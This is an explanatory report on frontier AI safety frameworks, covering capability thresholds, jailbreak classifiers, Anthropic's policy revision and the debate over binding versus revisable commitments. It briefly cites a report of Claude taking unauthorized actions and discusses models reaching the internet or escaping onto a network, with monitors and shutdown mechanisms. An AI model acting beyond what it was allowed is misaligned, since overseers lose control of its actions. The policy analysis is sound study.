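# Frontier safety frameworks as preparation: what they achieve and what other crises teach

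## What are frontier safety frameworks, and what does preparation mean?

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out which dangerous abilities it will look for in its most capable models, and what it will do if it finds them. The companies use different names for it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework; and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. All three deal mainly with catastrophes, meaning harm to a great many people or tens of billions of dollars in economic damage. Other policies cover everyday faults such as wrong answers.

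### One threshold, from test to decision

The parts of a framework are easiest to see in a single example, such as AI help with biological weapons, which is among the threats companies cover most often.

The case begins with the worry that someone with a little scientific training, but no specialist skill, could make a biological weapon with a model's help. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, calls spelling out this threat "threat modelling". Analysts trace the path from the model to the disaster and ask who the attacker is, which tasks they would have to complete, and where the model would make a difference.

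The next part of a framework is the capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, compares the companies' thresholds. OpenAI has two for biology. A model is "High" if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic technical background in the area) meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. A model is "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process without a human once connected to the right equipment.

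The 2021 baseline in that definition matters because if OpenAI instead compared each new model with whatever was already on the market, each might be only slightly more dangerous than the last, and none would ever reach the threshold. The Forum calls this drift "risk creep". But a fixed baseline can also hold back a careful company while its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. Other companies set different thresholds. In the version that METR quotes, Anthropic set its threshold at significantly helping people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to obtain and use such a weapon, while Google DeepMind referred to the extra harm expected "at severe scale".

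The company then has to test whether the model has reached the threshold. Testing this directly would mean watching a novice build a weapon, so the company gathers indirect evidence. Biologists write hard questions and compare the model's answers with those of experts. Researchers run "uplift trials", in which novices attempt a task with the model's help. Somebody has to judge whether the results are enough to conclude that the model has reached the threshold.

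OpenAI faced that judgement in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and runs code for users. In the *ChatGPT agent System Card*, the safety report published with the model, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. As a precaution, it still treated the model as High and switched on the safeguards for that level.

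Safeguards come in two broad types. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Others limit what users can get out of the model. The company trains it to refuse dangerous requests and adds classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations and block the dangerous ones. The Forum treats the adequacy of these safeguards as a separate threshold. A company may release a model that has crossed the capability threshold only if the remaining risk is acceptable.

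By November 2026 OpenAI no longer described the biological threshold as a precaution. It determined that its new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, meet the High level, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Mowshowitz doubted that the models belonged at Critical but was not confident that they didn't, which gives some idea of how much the tests leave to judgement.

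SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, also tested Astra's safeguards before release. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the group got access on 26 October and sent preliminary findings four days later. With the classifiers switched off, an early variant of the model rarely refused the requests in one of the group's misuse tests. OpenAI supplied an updated variant, which refused all of them, and released the model on 17 November. The variants with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the weakness was in the model's own refusals, and the classifiers had made up for it.

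The last part is the decision-maker. At OpenAI, a committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models. Elsewhere it is harder to tell who has the final word, and the Future of Life Institute complained in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that frameworks sometimes lack clear decision authority.

Together, these parts make an if-then commitment: if a model can do X, the company will have Y in place or not proceed. Not every framework makes the full commitment. Of the twelve that METR examined, nine had capability thresholds and eight had conditions for halting development.

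### Where the frameworks came from

METR introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023. Anthropic published the first one on 19 September that year, OpenAI followed with a "beta" version on 18 December, and Google DeepMind published its own on 17 May 2024. The dates come from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how the documents have changed. Also in May 2024, sixteen companies at the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and AI developers, promised to publish frameworks. Four more have since made the same promise.

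Seven companies published their first versions in February 2025 alone. METR counted twelve companies with a framework in December 2025, and Zhu still found twelve in September 2026: the three already named, plus Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI. Companies keep revising their frameworks. Anthropic's is in its ninth version, numbered 3.4 and in force since July 2026. Anthropic (2026) still describes it as voluntary, though California and the European Union now have laws that bear on such documents.

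### Two views of what a framework is worth

Most published assessments treat the frameworks as rules and judge each one by how much its text constrains what the company may do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The Future of Life Institute concluded that the frameworks have "weak teeth". Zhu adds that if a company can revise a standard without anyone noticing, nobody can hold the company to it. Of the material changes that Zhu traced between versions, 75% weakened or removed a commitment.

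On the preparation view, a framework is valuable to the extent that it makes the company ready, even if the company can revise it. A ready company has run the tests, built the safeguards and decided who will make decisions before it needs any of them. The Frontier Model Forum describes the frameworks partly this way, as preparation for capabilities and risks that have not yet emerged. It says the if-then structure keeps a company from spending on safeguards too early or starting on them too late.

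The two views can lead to different judgments of the same event. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and removed some of the consequences it had promised. Under the rule view, that was a loss regardless of what happened next, but under the preparation view, it depends on whether work on safeguards slowed down.

Someone who cares only about readiness may still want strict rules, because a company that really will hold back a model until the safeguards exist has an excellent reason to build them. The main question is how much of that work a company would still do under a promise it can rewrite, and we can't answer it by reading the frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the frameworks' effectiveness uncertain and notes that their practical impact depends on how well companies implement them, while outside assessments of whether companies comply remain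 limited.

### Building safeguards and being able to respond

Preparation covers both safeguard building and response capacity. Safeguard building means putting protections in place before a dangerous capability arrives. Response capacity is the ability to notice that something has gone wrong, decide what to do, contain the problem and inform others.

Anthropic's work on jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model past its safeguards, is an example of safeguard building. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in February 2026 the company set a public goal, due by 1 January 2027, of developing an in-house method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers. The method had to be at least as good as the combined efforts of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. The company's reason was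 that it might one day face attackers more sophisticated than any it could then imitate. It reported finishing in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run between April and September. Anthropic both set the goal and judged the result, so the report is weaker evidence than an outside test would be. The work is still an example of preparation, because nobody was attacking at the time and the company wanted to be ahead when somebody did.

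OpenAI published an example of response capacity on 18 November 2026. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, reported that OpenAI trains its models in environments without an internet connection, and that the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. For research workloads, the company also has a mechanism that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI had to build this mechanism in advance, but it belongs to response capacity because it does nothing until the other protections have failed. It is only one part of that capacity, and it is of little use if the person with authority to give the order can't be reached or if nobody has noticed a problem.

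Others also separate prevention from response. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which announced these measures, has a separate heading for incident response and disclosure. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) treats preventing misuse as one task and "response readiness when safeguards fail" as another.

The frameworks focus much more on preventing harm than on responding to it. METR sorted their contents under nine headings, including capability thresholds, weight security, deployment safeguards and the timing of tests, but none for incident response. Similarly, many of the briefs listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* concern thresholds, tests and ways of preventing misuse, and only one, from May 2026, has incident response in its title. Some frameworks do include provisions for response. Anthropic's October 2024 policy, for instance, required the company to show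 that it could find and fix jailbreaks promptly.

The Forum's argument for favoring prevention is that the risks in these frameworks may strike suddenly and be impossible to reverse, leaving a company no time to react. If so, money spent on prevention achieves more than money spent on response. That seems right for some disasters but not for others. If a model is stolen or gets loose on a company's network, the company may have hours or days in which a competent response makes a large difference. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recommends prompt response and containment for harms that are frequent and spread fast, and testing before release for harms that are hard to reverse, though it calls for a shutdown option even for the second group. It also assesses the readiness of 24 countries and finds particularly evident gaps in incident reporting,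 emergency response, post-incident review and cross-border exercises.

Most of the evidence about preparation from pandemics, disasters and war concerns response capacity, such as whether health officials act sooner, people leave a building in time, or a unit fights better. If drills work in those fields, AI companies have a good reason to hold them. But that would be much weaker evidence on whether a written threshold leads a company to build a classifier a year early. Sea walls and vaccine stockpiles are closer comparisons for that question.

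### Plans and exercises

The tools of response capacity have the same names in every field. Suppose a monitor detects at three in the morning that a model in training has reached the internet.

A plan lists who gets called in an emergency, who may stop the training run and whom the company must tell. Writing it can expose gaps, such as two managers each thinking the other was responsible for a decision. But having a plan doesn't show that the company could carry it out.

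Exercises rehearse a crisis with varying degrees of realism. In a tabletop exercise, the people who would be in charge sit in a room and talk through what they would do as a facilitator introduces events in stages, such as the engineer on duty not answering the phone or a journalist calling. Nobody touches a computer. Tabletop exercises need few resources and are good at revealing confusion about authority, but they can't show whether the stop button works. The Forum also lists them among the tools of threat modelling, where the aim is to learn how an attack might unfold. A company that has used them only for this purpose has not rehearsed its own response.

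A drill practises one task, repeatedly if necessary. For example, staff can time how long they take to stop a training run, which tests whether a figure like 35 seconds is right. A full-scale exercise moves people and equipment in close to real time, using the real systems and involving the night shift and perhaps an outside agency. It costs the most and catches failures that only appear when the parts have to work together.

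After an exercise or a real event, organisations hold an after-action review, a structured discussion of what happened and what to change. They still have to make the changes, and an organisation can record the same fault every year without fixing it.

### What would show that preparation worked

Preparation worked if the organisation responded to a crisis better than it would have unprepared. The outcome alone doesn't show this, because a good outcome may have been due to a mild crisis or talented staff, and a bad one might have been worse without preparation. Preparation can also make the response worse, when people lose time following a plan made for a different emergency.

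Researchers can't observe how an organisation that prepared for a crisis would have coped without preparing, so they have to use substitutes for that comparison. They can compare organisations that prepared with similar ones that did not, but rich and well-run organisations tend both to plan more and to cope better, which makes the plans look more effective than they are. They can compare one organisation before and after training, if nothing else changed in between. Assigning the training at random is the best method where it is feasible. In a single incident, they can pick out an action that went well and ask why people took it. If an operator shut down the right system because she had done it in a drill the month before, that is decent evidence that the drill helped.

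To judge how much a framework contributed to a company's safeguards, we have to ask what the company would have built without it, and when. OpenAI had biological safeguards ready to switch on in July 2025. Its framework deserves credit for them only if they would have come later or been worse without the High threshold, and fear of scandal or lawsuits also gave OpenAI a reason to build them. Similarly, SecureBio caught weak refusals in 2026 and OpenAI fixed them before release, but OpenAI might have brought in outside testers even without a framework.

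## Why do some people value the frameworks as preparation, and why do others object?

Holden Karnofsky makes the fullest case for the preparation view. He worked with METR on the original idea in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He led the rewrite that became version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and published a long defence of it when it was released on 24 February 2026. He was defending his own work and his employer, but he was also fairly frank about what had gone wrong with the earlier versions, which he had helped to promote.

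### Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky had three goals for the frameworks in 2023. He wanted them to be a forcing function, a public goal or deadline that makes an organisation do work it would otherwise put off. If a company has declared it unsafe to train a model with ability X without safeguards Y, it will try hard to have Y in time. He also wanted the frameworks to be a testbed for regulation, since lawmakers find it easier to require something that companies already do. And he hoped that tying tests to particular threats, and publishing the results, would help people agree on how dangerous the models were.

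The frameworks can be useful preparation without being unbreakable promises. A company will work to avoid the embarrassment of missing its own public standard, even if it could legally drop that standard. Legislators can copy safeguards that companies adopted voluntarily, and people can learn from test results whatever the company does next. Karnofsky says that a voluntary pause in AI development was never a core goal. METR's original proposal allowed a company to continue if careless competitors were racing ahead, provided that it openly admitted that this was no longer safe and had pushed hard for regulation.

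Karnofsky credits the old policy's forcing function with protections against jailbreaks that Anthropic would not otherwise have achieved, but preparation for the next stage went badly. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and people at the company generally understood the levels above ASL-3 to require protecting model weights from state-backed hackers. Leadership thought there was a reasonable chance that models would need those protections within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build them that fast without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it almost as much. He says the urgency of the earlier work disappeared. Staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or improve security gradually and hope that the deadline never came.

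Karnofsky concludes from this that a forcing function works best when the goal is ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial. He suggests that a runner will run faster trying to beat her own best time than trying to break the world record. Protection against jailbreaks was ambitious and turned out to be achievable. The ASL-3 security standard was less clear, because staff disagreed about what it meant. Some thought it required protection against theft by sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it excluded those employees, and he thinks the company could probably have met that standard without some of the special measures it built.

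"Robustly beneficial" means that the goal will still look worthwhile if circumstances change. On this point, Karnofsky criticises his own earlier advice, which stressed protecting model weights. He now worries that this emphasis drew effort away from the many small, dull improvements that make a company more secure in general.

In the last step of his argument, Karnofsky says he now expects a long "grey zone" in which a company can't make a good case that the risk is low or a convincing case that it is high. The early frameworks assumed that a model would cross a recognisable line, after which the company could show everyone that the danger was real. Anthropic entered the grey zone on biological weapons in May 2025, when it switched on its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer argue well enough that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after considerable work that included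 a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks that if a company paused at such a point, most people would see it as crying wolf, and that its competitors would find it easier to raise money and hire.

Someone could accept all of this and draw the opposite conclusion, because a company's failure to show that its product is safe would normally be a reason to hold the product back. Karnofsky admits that he overestimated how many policymakers would see AI that way. His conclusion therefore depends on the grey zone and also on a political judgement that stopping alone would achieve little because nobody else would follow.

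Nearly all of his examples are about building safeguards, such as classifiers, limits on how fast data can leave the company's network, and security against theft. He says very little about who would take charge if a model escaped or how quickly they could act. He describes the company's Responsible Scaling Officer meeting regularly with many departments to keep the jailbreak work on track. People who already know each other may well respond better in an emergency, but he doesn't argue this, and his evidence wouldn't support it.

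### What version 3 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Most readers took this to mean that the company would pause alone if it had to. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, that the commitment was never quite unconditional. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in the second version broadened this to cover any competitor about to reach one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

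Version 3 removed the language that implied a pause and divided the old promises into plans Anthropic will follow whatever its competitors do and recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it will promote but can't commit to following alone. For models that could help someone with a basic technical background make a known biological weapon, the company promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. Defending model weights against state-level thieves is now only an industry-wide recommendation. Williams and Freund found that Anthropic had weakened its promises about future safeguards but had not lowered any already in place.

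Two new documents are meant to make up for this. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report covering its public models and some it uses only internally. The report must assess the overall risk and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify it. If the argument for going ahead depends heavily on competitors being just as dangerous, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission. The second document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists dated safety goals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) calls these "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress" and says they are not hard commitments.

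Anthropic still promises to wait in one case. If it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, the company will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

The four later versions did not change this structure. According to Anthropic's notes on the changes, version 3.1 in April clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Version 3.2 let the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and gave it a say in who conducts them, and version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 was the newest listed on Anthropic's policy page on 2 December 2026. The Roadmap changes more often. In October the company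 added to it a plan to publish policy proposals on the speed of AI research by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### People had relied on the old promises

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, had been asking whether Anthropic was breaking an earlier assurance that it wouldn't push AI capabilities forward. He says employees told him that the company's safety policy, at least, was a real commitment. More than a dozen times, he says, they told him it bound them to a mast, as Odysseus had his sailors bind him so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) collects this and several similar accounts. When one critic complained that the first version of the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher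 there, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic plainly hadn't read the document.

Mowshowitz believes that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. People had chosen jobs partly because of such promises. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a critic he quotes, adds that Anthropic and its staff used the commitments to dismiss opponents and to argue for voluntary promises when governments were more open to stricter regulation.

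Karnofsky replies that the policy always allowed for revision and included an escape clause. He accepts that readers could easily take it as a binding promise, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. But he had expected a first attempt at a new kind of policy to change a great deal, and he wants people to judge each change on its merits. He also says he has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. Hubinger maintains that he only said where the lines were, never that they couldn't move.

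Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, went further. He wrote that the first version's text and many employees' statements, including his own, had presented the commitments as much more ironclad than version 3 does, and that this showed poor judgement. His concession makes it hard to argue that outsiders simply misread the policy.

Habryka doesn't want the old policy back. He calls it obviously unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thinks people who break promises should be held accountable. Mowshowitz credits the company with admitting the change openly before it had to break the old policy in practice. The complaint is compatible with Karnofsky's view of what makes a good safety goal. But he plays down a problem it raises, because other people base their own preparations on such promises. A government that expected Anthropic to stop at a certain threshold would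 have had less reason to get ready for a model beyond it.

### Whether a goal works without consequences

Under Anthropic's old policy, a team that missed its safety target could in theory delay the company's next model, but now the company would just have to acknowledge the miss in its next report, which might be awkward. Mowshowitz thinks that listing aspirations makes the work more likely to get done but does little to hold a company to it once the company no longer wants to do it. He expects Anthropic to invest too little in precautions without the threat of having to stop.

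Karnofsky agrees that the threat is weaker, but doubts that it was the main reason people at the company cooperated. In his experience, they cooperated because everyone knew that the leadership had publicly backed a goal, so anyone who got in its way met resistance and might have to explain themselves to someone senior. Embarrassment, annoyed bosses and poor performance reviews can still create that pressure. He also expects specific, realistic goals to motivate people better than remote ones, but calls it an open question whether the gain outweighs the loss.

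Mowshowitz answers part of this well. Embarrassment works only if people react badly when a company breaks its word, and Karnofsky had treated people's anger over version 3 as a further sign that hard commitments were a mistake. If a company can expect forgiveness for revising its goals, embarrassment won't do much.

The record since February gives Karnofsky some support. Anthropic finished its automated search for jailbreaks almost three months early, although it had expressed only moderate confidence that it would succeed. By April it had also launched its "moonshot" security projects, which seek unconventional defenses against the best-resourced attackers, and completed an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve safeguards. Those last two goals were much easier. A company can launch a research project without getting any safer, though Anthropic then replaced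 that goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves. None of the three shows what will happen when a goal seriously conflicts with a product launch. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic grades itself and also decides what to leave out of the public reports.

### Motivated reasoning

A company that weighs the arguments afresh each time will tend to decide to go ahead, because its staff own shares, its competitors are close, and each decision can look reasonable on its own. Chris Painter of METR, in a *Time* article quoted by Mowshowitz, fears a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger rises slowly and no single moment causes alarm. A fixed threshold would at least define a point at which to raise the alarm.

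Karnofsky thinks this worry is fair, but he replies that strict rules shift the motivated reasoning to judgments about whether the rules require action. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have obliged Anthropic to pause or slow down, at great cost. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on course to be good enough. He doesn't believe the company reached any unreasonable conclusions, but he didn't want to rely on that continuing. In February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating entry-level AI research. It added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

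The frameworks faced something close to a test in November 2026. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at the point where using AI to do AI research doubles the pace of progress. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company had told investors that it might "imminently" meet this threshold, and on 10 November it filed an amendment saying that it had. The company based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In a report dated the day before, it had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest model did not meet the threshold by itself.

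This is roughly the threshold Karnofsky had in mind when he described the old pressure. Under version 2, meeting it would have required protections that he thought impossible without a pause. Under version 3.4, Anthropic's own plan once it is met is to pursue the moonshot projects, keep and analyse logs of all its critical development work, run systematic alignment assessments, maintain its jailbreak testing and publish Risk Reports with outside review. Anthropic declared the threshold met after the policy had begun to require less in response, as Karnofsky's argument would lead us to expect. But the company was also about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a separate reason to be candid about a material risk. Critics can also point out that the announcement halted nothing, even though the threshold is one of the most serious in the policy.

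### Preparing well and still going ahead

Critics of the preparation view think the most important case is one where a company has built every safeguard on its list and still faces a model they can't contain. Mowshowitz reads Karnofsky as saying that Anthropic will do its best with precautions and then release its models more or less regardless, unless the result would obviously be a disaster. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that if its competitors were all transparently doing the right thing, Anthropic would do as well or better. Mowshowitz was not reassured, since "reality does not grade on a curve" and even the most careful company may not be careful enough.

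Karnofsky believes that a unilateral pause could be right in some circumstances, and he has privately written down what those might be. But they depend on the politics at the time and on what evidence the company could show, and he isn't confident he can describe them well enough in advance to promise anything. He also gives competition as a reason not to promise a pause. If the more careful companies stop and the less careful ones carry on, he argues, the careful ones lose their influence and the technology arrives anyway.

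Others reject his premise about the alternatives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks international coordination is likely to be necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious. Work on a company's Roadmap would not answer his objection, because he doesn't think companies are only a year or two from knowing how to make a superintelligent system safe.

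*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay to which Lifland was responding, complicates the dispute. In it, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", although the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. The company had decided that the next generation needed better alignment and security than were in place at the time, and wanted the extra weeks to improve both.

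This is an if-then commitment, but Anthropic made it to itself and revealed it afterwards. No incident forced the decision, whereas one had forced an earlier interruption, described in Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). During that interruption, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and required each team to meet set criteria before returning to its old job. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research to make later models more capable.

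So a company with a revisable policy slowed down even though its published rules didn't require it to. Karnofsky had doubted that any leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused "for an extended period, in a way that is importantly costly". Whether six weeks is enough is a matter of opinion. Amodei calls the delay very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) still considers the standard that Anthropic wants others to follow "woefully inadequate".

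Because the race is close, the remaining promise in version 3.4 is also hard to trigger. Anthropic has to wait only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and it will seldom have that evidence if its competitors are usually a few months behind.

### When does binding beat a revisable goal?

Much of the dispute depends on a few quantities, and an example with invented numbers shows how they interact. Suppose a company promises today to delay any model with a certain ability until a certain safeguard is ready. Let p be the probability that the promise suits the situation when such a model arrives.

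Keeping the promise does 10 units of good if it fits the situation and 6 units of harm if it doesn't, perhaps because the safeguard turned out to be useless and a careless competitor took the lead during the delay. Dropping the promise is worth zero either way.

A company that has truly bound itself keeps the promise no matter what, so the expected value is 10p − 6(1 − p). A company with a revisable goal can drop it when it doesn't fit, and we generously assume that it always does so. But it may also drop a goal that does fit, because keeping it is expensive. If it keeps such a goal 60% of the time, the revisable goal is worth 0.6 × 10p, or 6p.

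Let p be the chance that the promise fits. At p = 0.5, a binding promise is worth 2 and a revisable goal is worth 3, so the revisable goal is better. At p = 0.7, the binding promise is better, because it is worth 5.2 and the goal 4.2. They are equal at p = 0.6. In general, binding is better when p is greater than H ÷ (H + (1 − k)B), where B is the good done by keeping a promise that fits, H is the harm done by keeping one that doesn't, and k is the chance that the company keeps a good goal voluntarily.

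| Chance of keeping a good goal voluntarily (k) | Good done if it fits (B) | Harm done if it doesn't (H) | Binding is better when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 6 | 43% |
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 90% | 10 | 6 | 86% |
| 60% | 10 | 15 | 79% |
| 60% | 100 | 6 | 13% |

*All numbers are invented.*

Karnofsky's position amounts to a low p, a high H and a fairly high k. He has become less confident that anyone can write the right commitment years in advance. He thinks a badly chosen one does serious damage by distorting a company's risk assessments and delaying its models. He also expects public goals, backed by staff who care about safety, to get most of the good work done anyway.

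His critics mostly dispute the value of k. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the AI companies whom Mowshowitz quotes, could recall only one case of a company keeping a safety promise after it became expensive. If he is right, k is close to zero and binding is the better choice even when p is below one half. Lifland would dispute H as well, since he wants development to stop and would hardly count an unnecessary delay as a harm. Both sides believe that a catastrophe is at stake, but those who fear that a company will ignore its own limits count it in B, while those who fear that careless companies will overtake careful ones count it in H.

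The example also suggests that a company shouldn't treat all its promises alike. Some make sense in almost any future, so there is little reason not to fix them in advance. For example, Williams and Freund propose minimum staffing or investment for the Roadmap's goals, and board approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability. Version 3.4 already has a few such promises, including a fixed schedule for Risk Reports and a roughly annual outside check on whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. A promise to delay a model until a particular defence exists is much riskier because it depends on predicting what the future will look like.

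A company may also have no way to bind itself. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer can propose changes to the policy, and the board can approve them after consulting the Trust. Karnofsky says that version 3 took him about a year of hard work, so the old policy was at least slow to change. But it did change when competitive pressure became strong enough. To make a promise it can't rewrite, the company would need someone else to enforce it, through a law or a contract.

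### What Eisenhower meant

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic broke its word, but he grants that the preparation view has a point: "Even when plans are worthless, planning is essential". He was echoing Dwight Eisenhower, who as US president told an audience in Washington on 14 November 1957 that "plans are worthless, but planning is everything". Eisenhower said he had heard the line long ago in the Army.

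Eisenhower was speaking to the National Defense Executive Reserve, civilian executives who had agreed to take government posts in a national emergency. He told them that an emergency is by definition unexpected, so it won't happen the way they have planned for. When it comes, he said, they should first discard their plans and start again, but they can't do that intelligently if they haven't been planning. He saw planning as a way to stay familiar with the kind of problem they might one day have to solve.

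This supports Karnofsky in one respect, because a company shouldn't have to follow a plan to the letter years later if the details were bound to be wrong. But Eisenhower was talking about plans as forecasts, which their owners can discard without wronging anybody. Anthropic's old policy was also a promise to outsiders, and the thought the company put into writing it didn't help the people who relied on it. A plan can also fail in a way Eisenhower didn't mention, when an organisation writes it mainly to reassure others and nobody learns much from the work.

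He was also concerned with people's ability to respond, whereas Karnofsky writes about building safeguards. The executives in that audience would have to act themselves, and the benefit of planning was what they learned from it. A classifier works whether or not the engineer on duty helped plan it, but when a model does something that no classifier was built to catch, it matters a good deal whether she has thought about that kind of problem before.

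## What have the frameworks led companies to build?

Most of the evidence about what the frameworks have produced comes from the companies that wrote them. The companies choose what to publish, usually run the tests that show a safeguard working, and have a reason to credit their own policies. But since 2025 they have published enough, including some unflattering details, to give a rough idea of which safeguards the frameworks led to and which had other causes.

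### Anthropic's ASL-3 protections

ASL-3, which Anthropic activated in May 2025, combined two standards. One covered attempts to get a model's help with chemical or biological weapons, and the other covered theft of the model's weights.

The main defence against misuse was a set of programs that Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers. According to Karnofsky, researchers gave them priority largely because the Responsible Scaling Policy had created pressure to make the models hard to jailbreak. Engineers then had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve Claude to customers, keep those systems fast and cheap, and update those systems whenever the classifiers changed. Other staff handled complaints from customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked. Somebody also had to decide whether to grant exemptions requested by customers such as vaccine companies. Because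 other companies also offer Claude on their platforms, Anthropic had to make sure that they ran the same classifiers.

The teams doing this work had different bosses, other priorities and their own ideas about what was dangerous. Karnofsky thinks that without a declared goal, some of them would have done their part and others wouldn't, and the protection would have been weak. This is plausible because a small change in each team's behaviour can greatly change the chance that all of them do their part. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the protection needs six teams and each has an independent 80% chance of doing its part unprompted. All six will do so only 26% of the time. If a public goal backed by leadership raises each team's chance to 95%, that rises to 74%.

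Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have got this far without the policy. He bases this on watching the work, but he also advised on it, so he is hardly neutral. He calls the result a partial success and isn't sure it deserved all the effort it got, partly because the classifiers guard against novices making weapons, which he doesn't count among the very worst dangers from AI.

OpenAI was doing similar work at about the same time. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that OpenAI set out plans for stronger biological safeguards in June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold. It switched those safeguards on in July. The two frameworks may have worked as intended, or two companies whose models were becoming dangerous in the same way might have reacted similarly without any framework. A comparison with a company that had equally capable models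 and no framework would help show which, but nearly all the leading American developers had published one by then.

The results on theft were mixed. The policy led Anthropic to expand its security work faster, which Karnofsky thinks was good, and to put a lot of effort into limiting how quickly data can leave its network. A large model's weights are an enormous file, so a thief who has broken in still has to get it out. To use invented numbers, a one-terabyte file leaves in under 17 minutes at a gigabyte a second, but takes about 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second, which gives defenders more than a day to notice. Karnofsky considers these limits a reasonable bet, but he warns that when staff think a requirement is unreasonable, they may satisfy its wording and forget its purpose.

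Anthropic also wrote a report on the safeguards to explain to its board and the public why it believed it had met the standard. Karnofsky, who worked on the report, found it useful. Collecting information for it from all over the company showed the writers where the protections were weakest and which parts of their argument everything else depended on. After publication, when somebody proposed changing a classifier or granting an exemption, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update. This is only one insider's recollection, but the mechanism takes few resources and doesn't depend on anybody threatening to pause.

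The policy produced much less at the next level up, where the required defences were out of reach.

### Astra reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold

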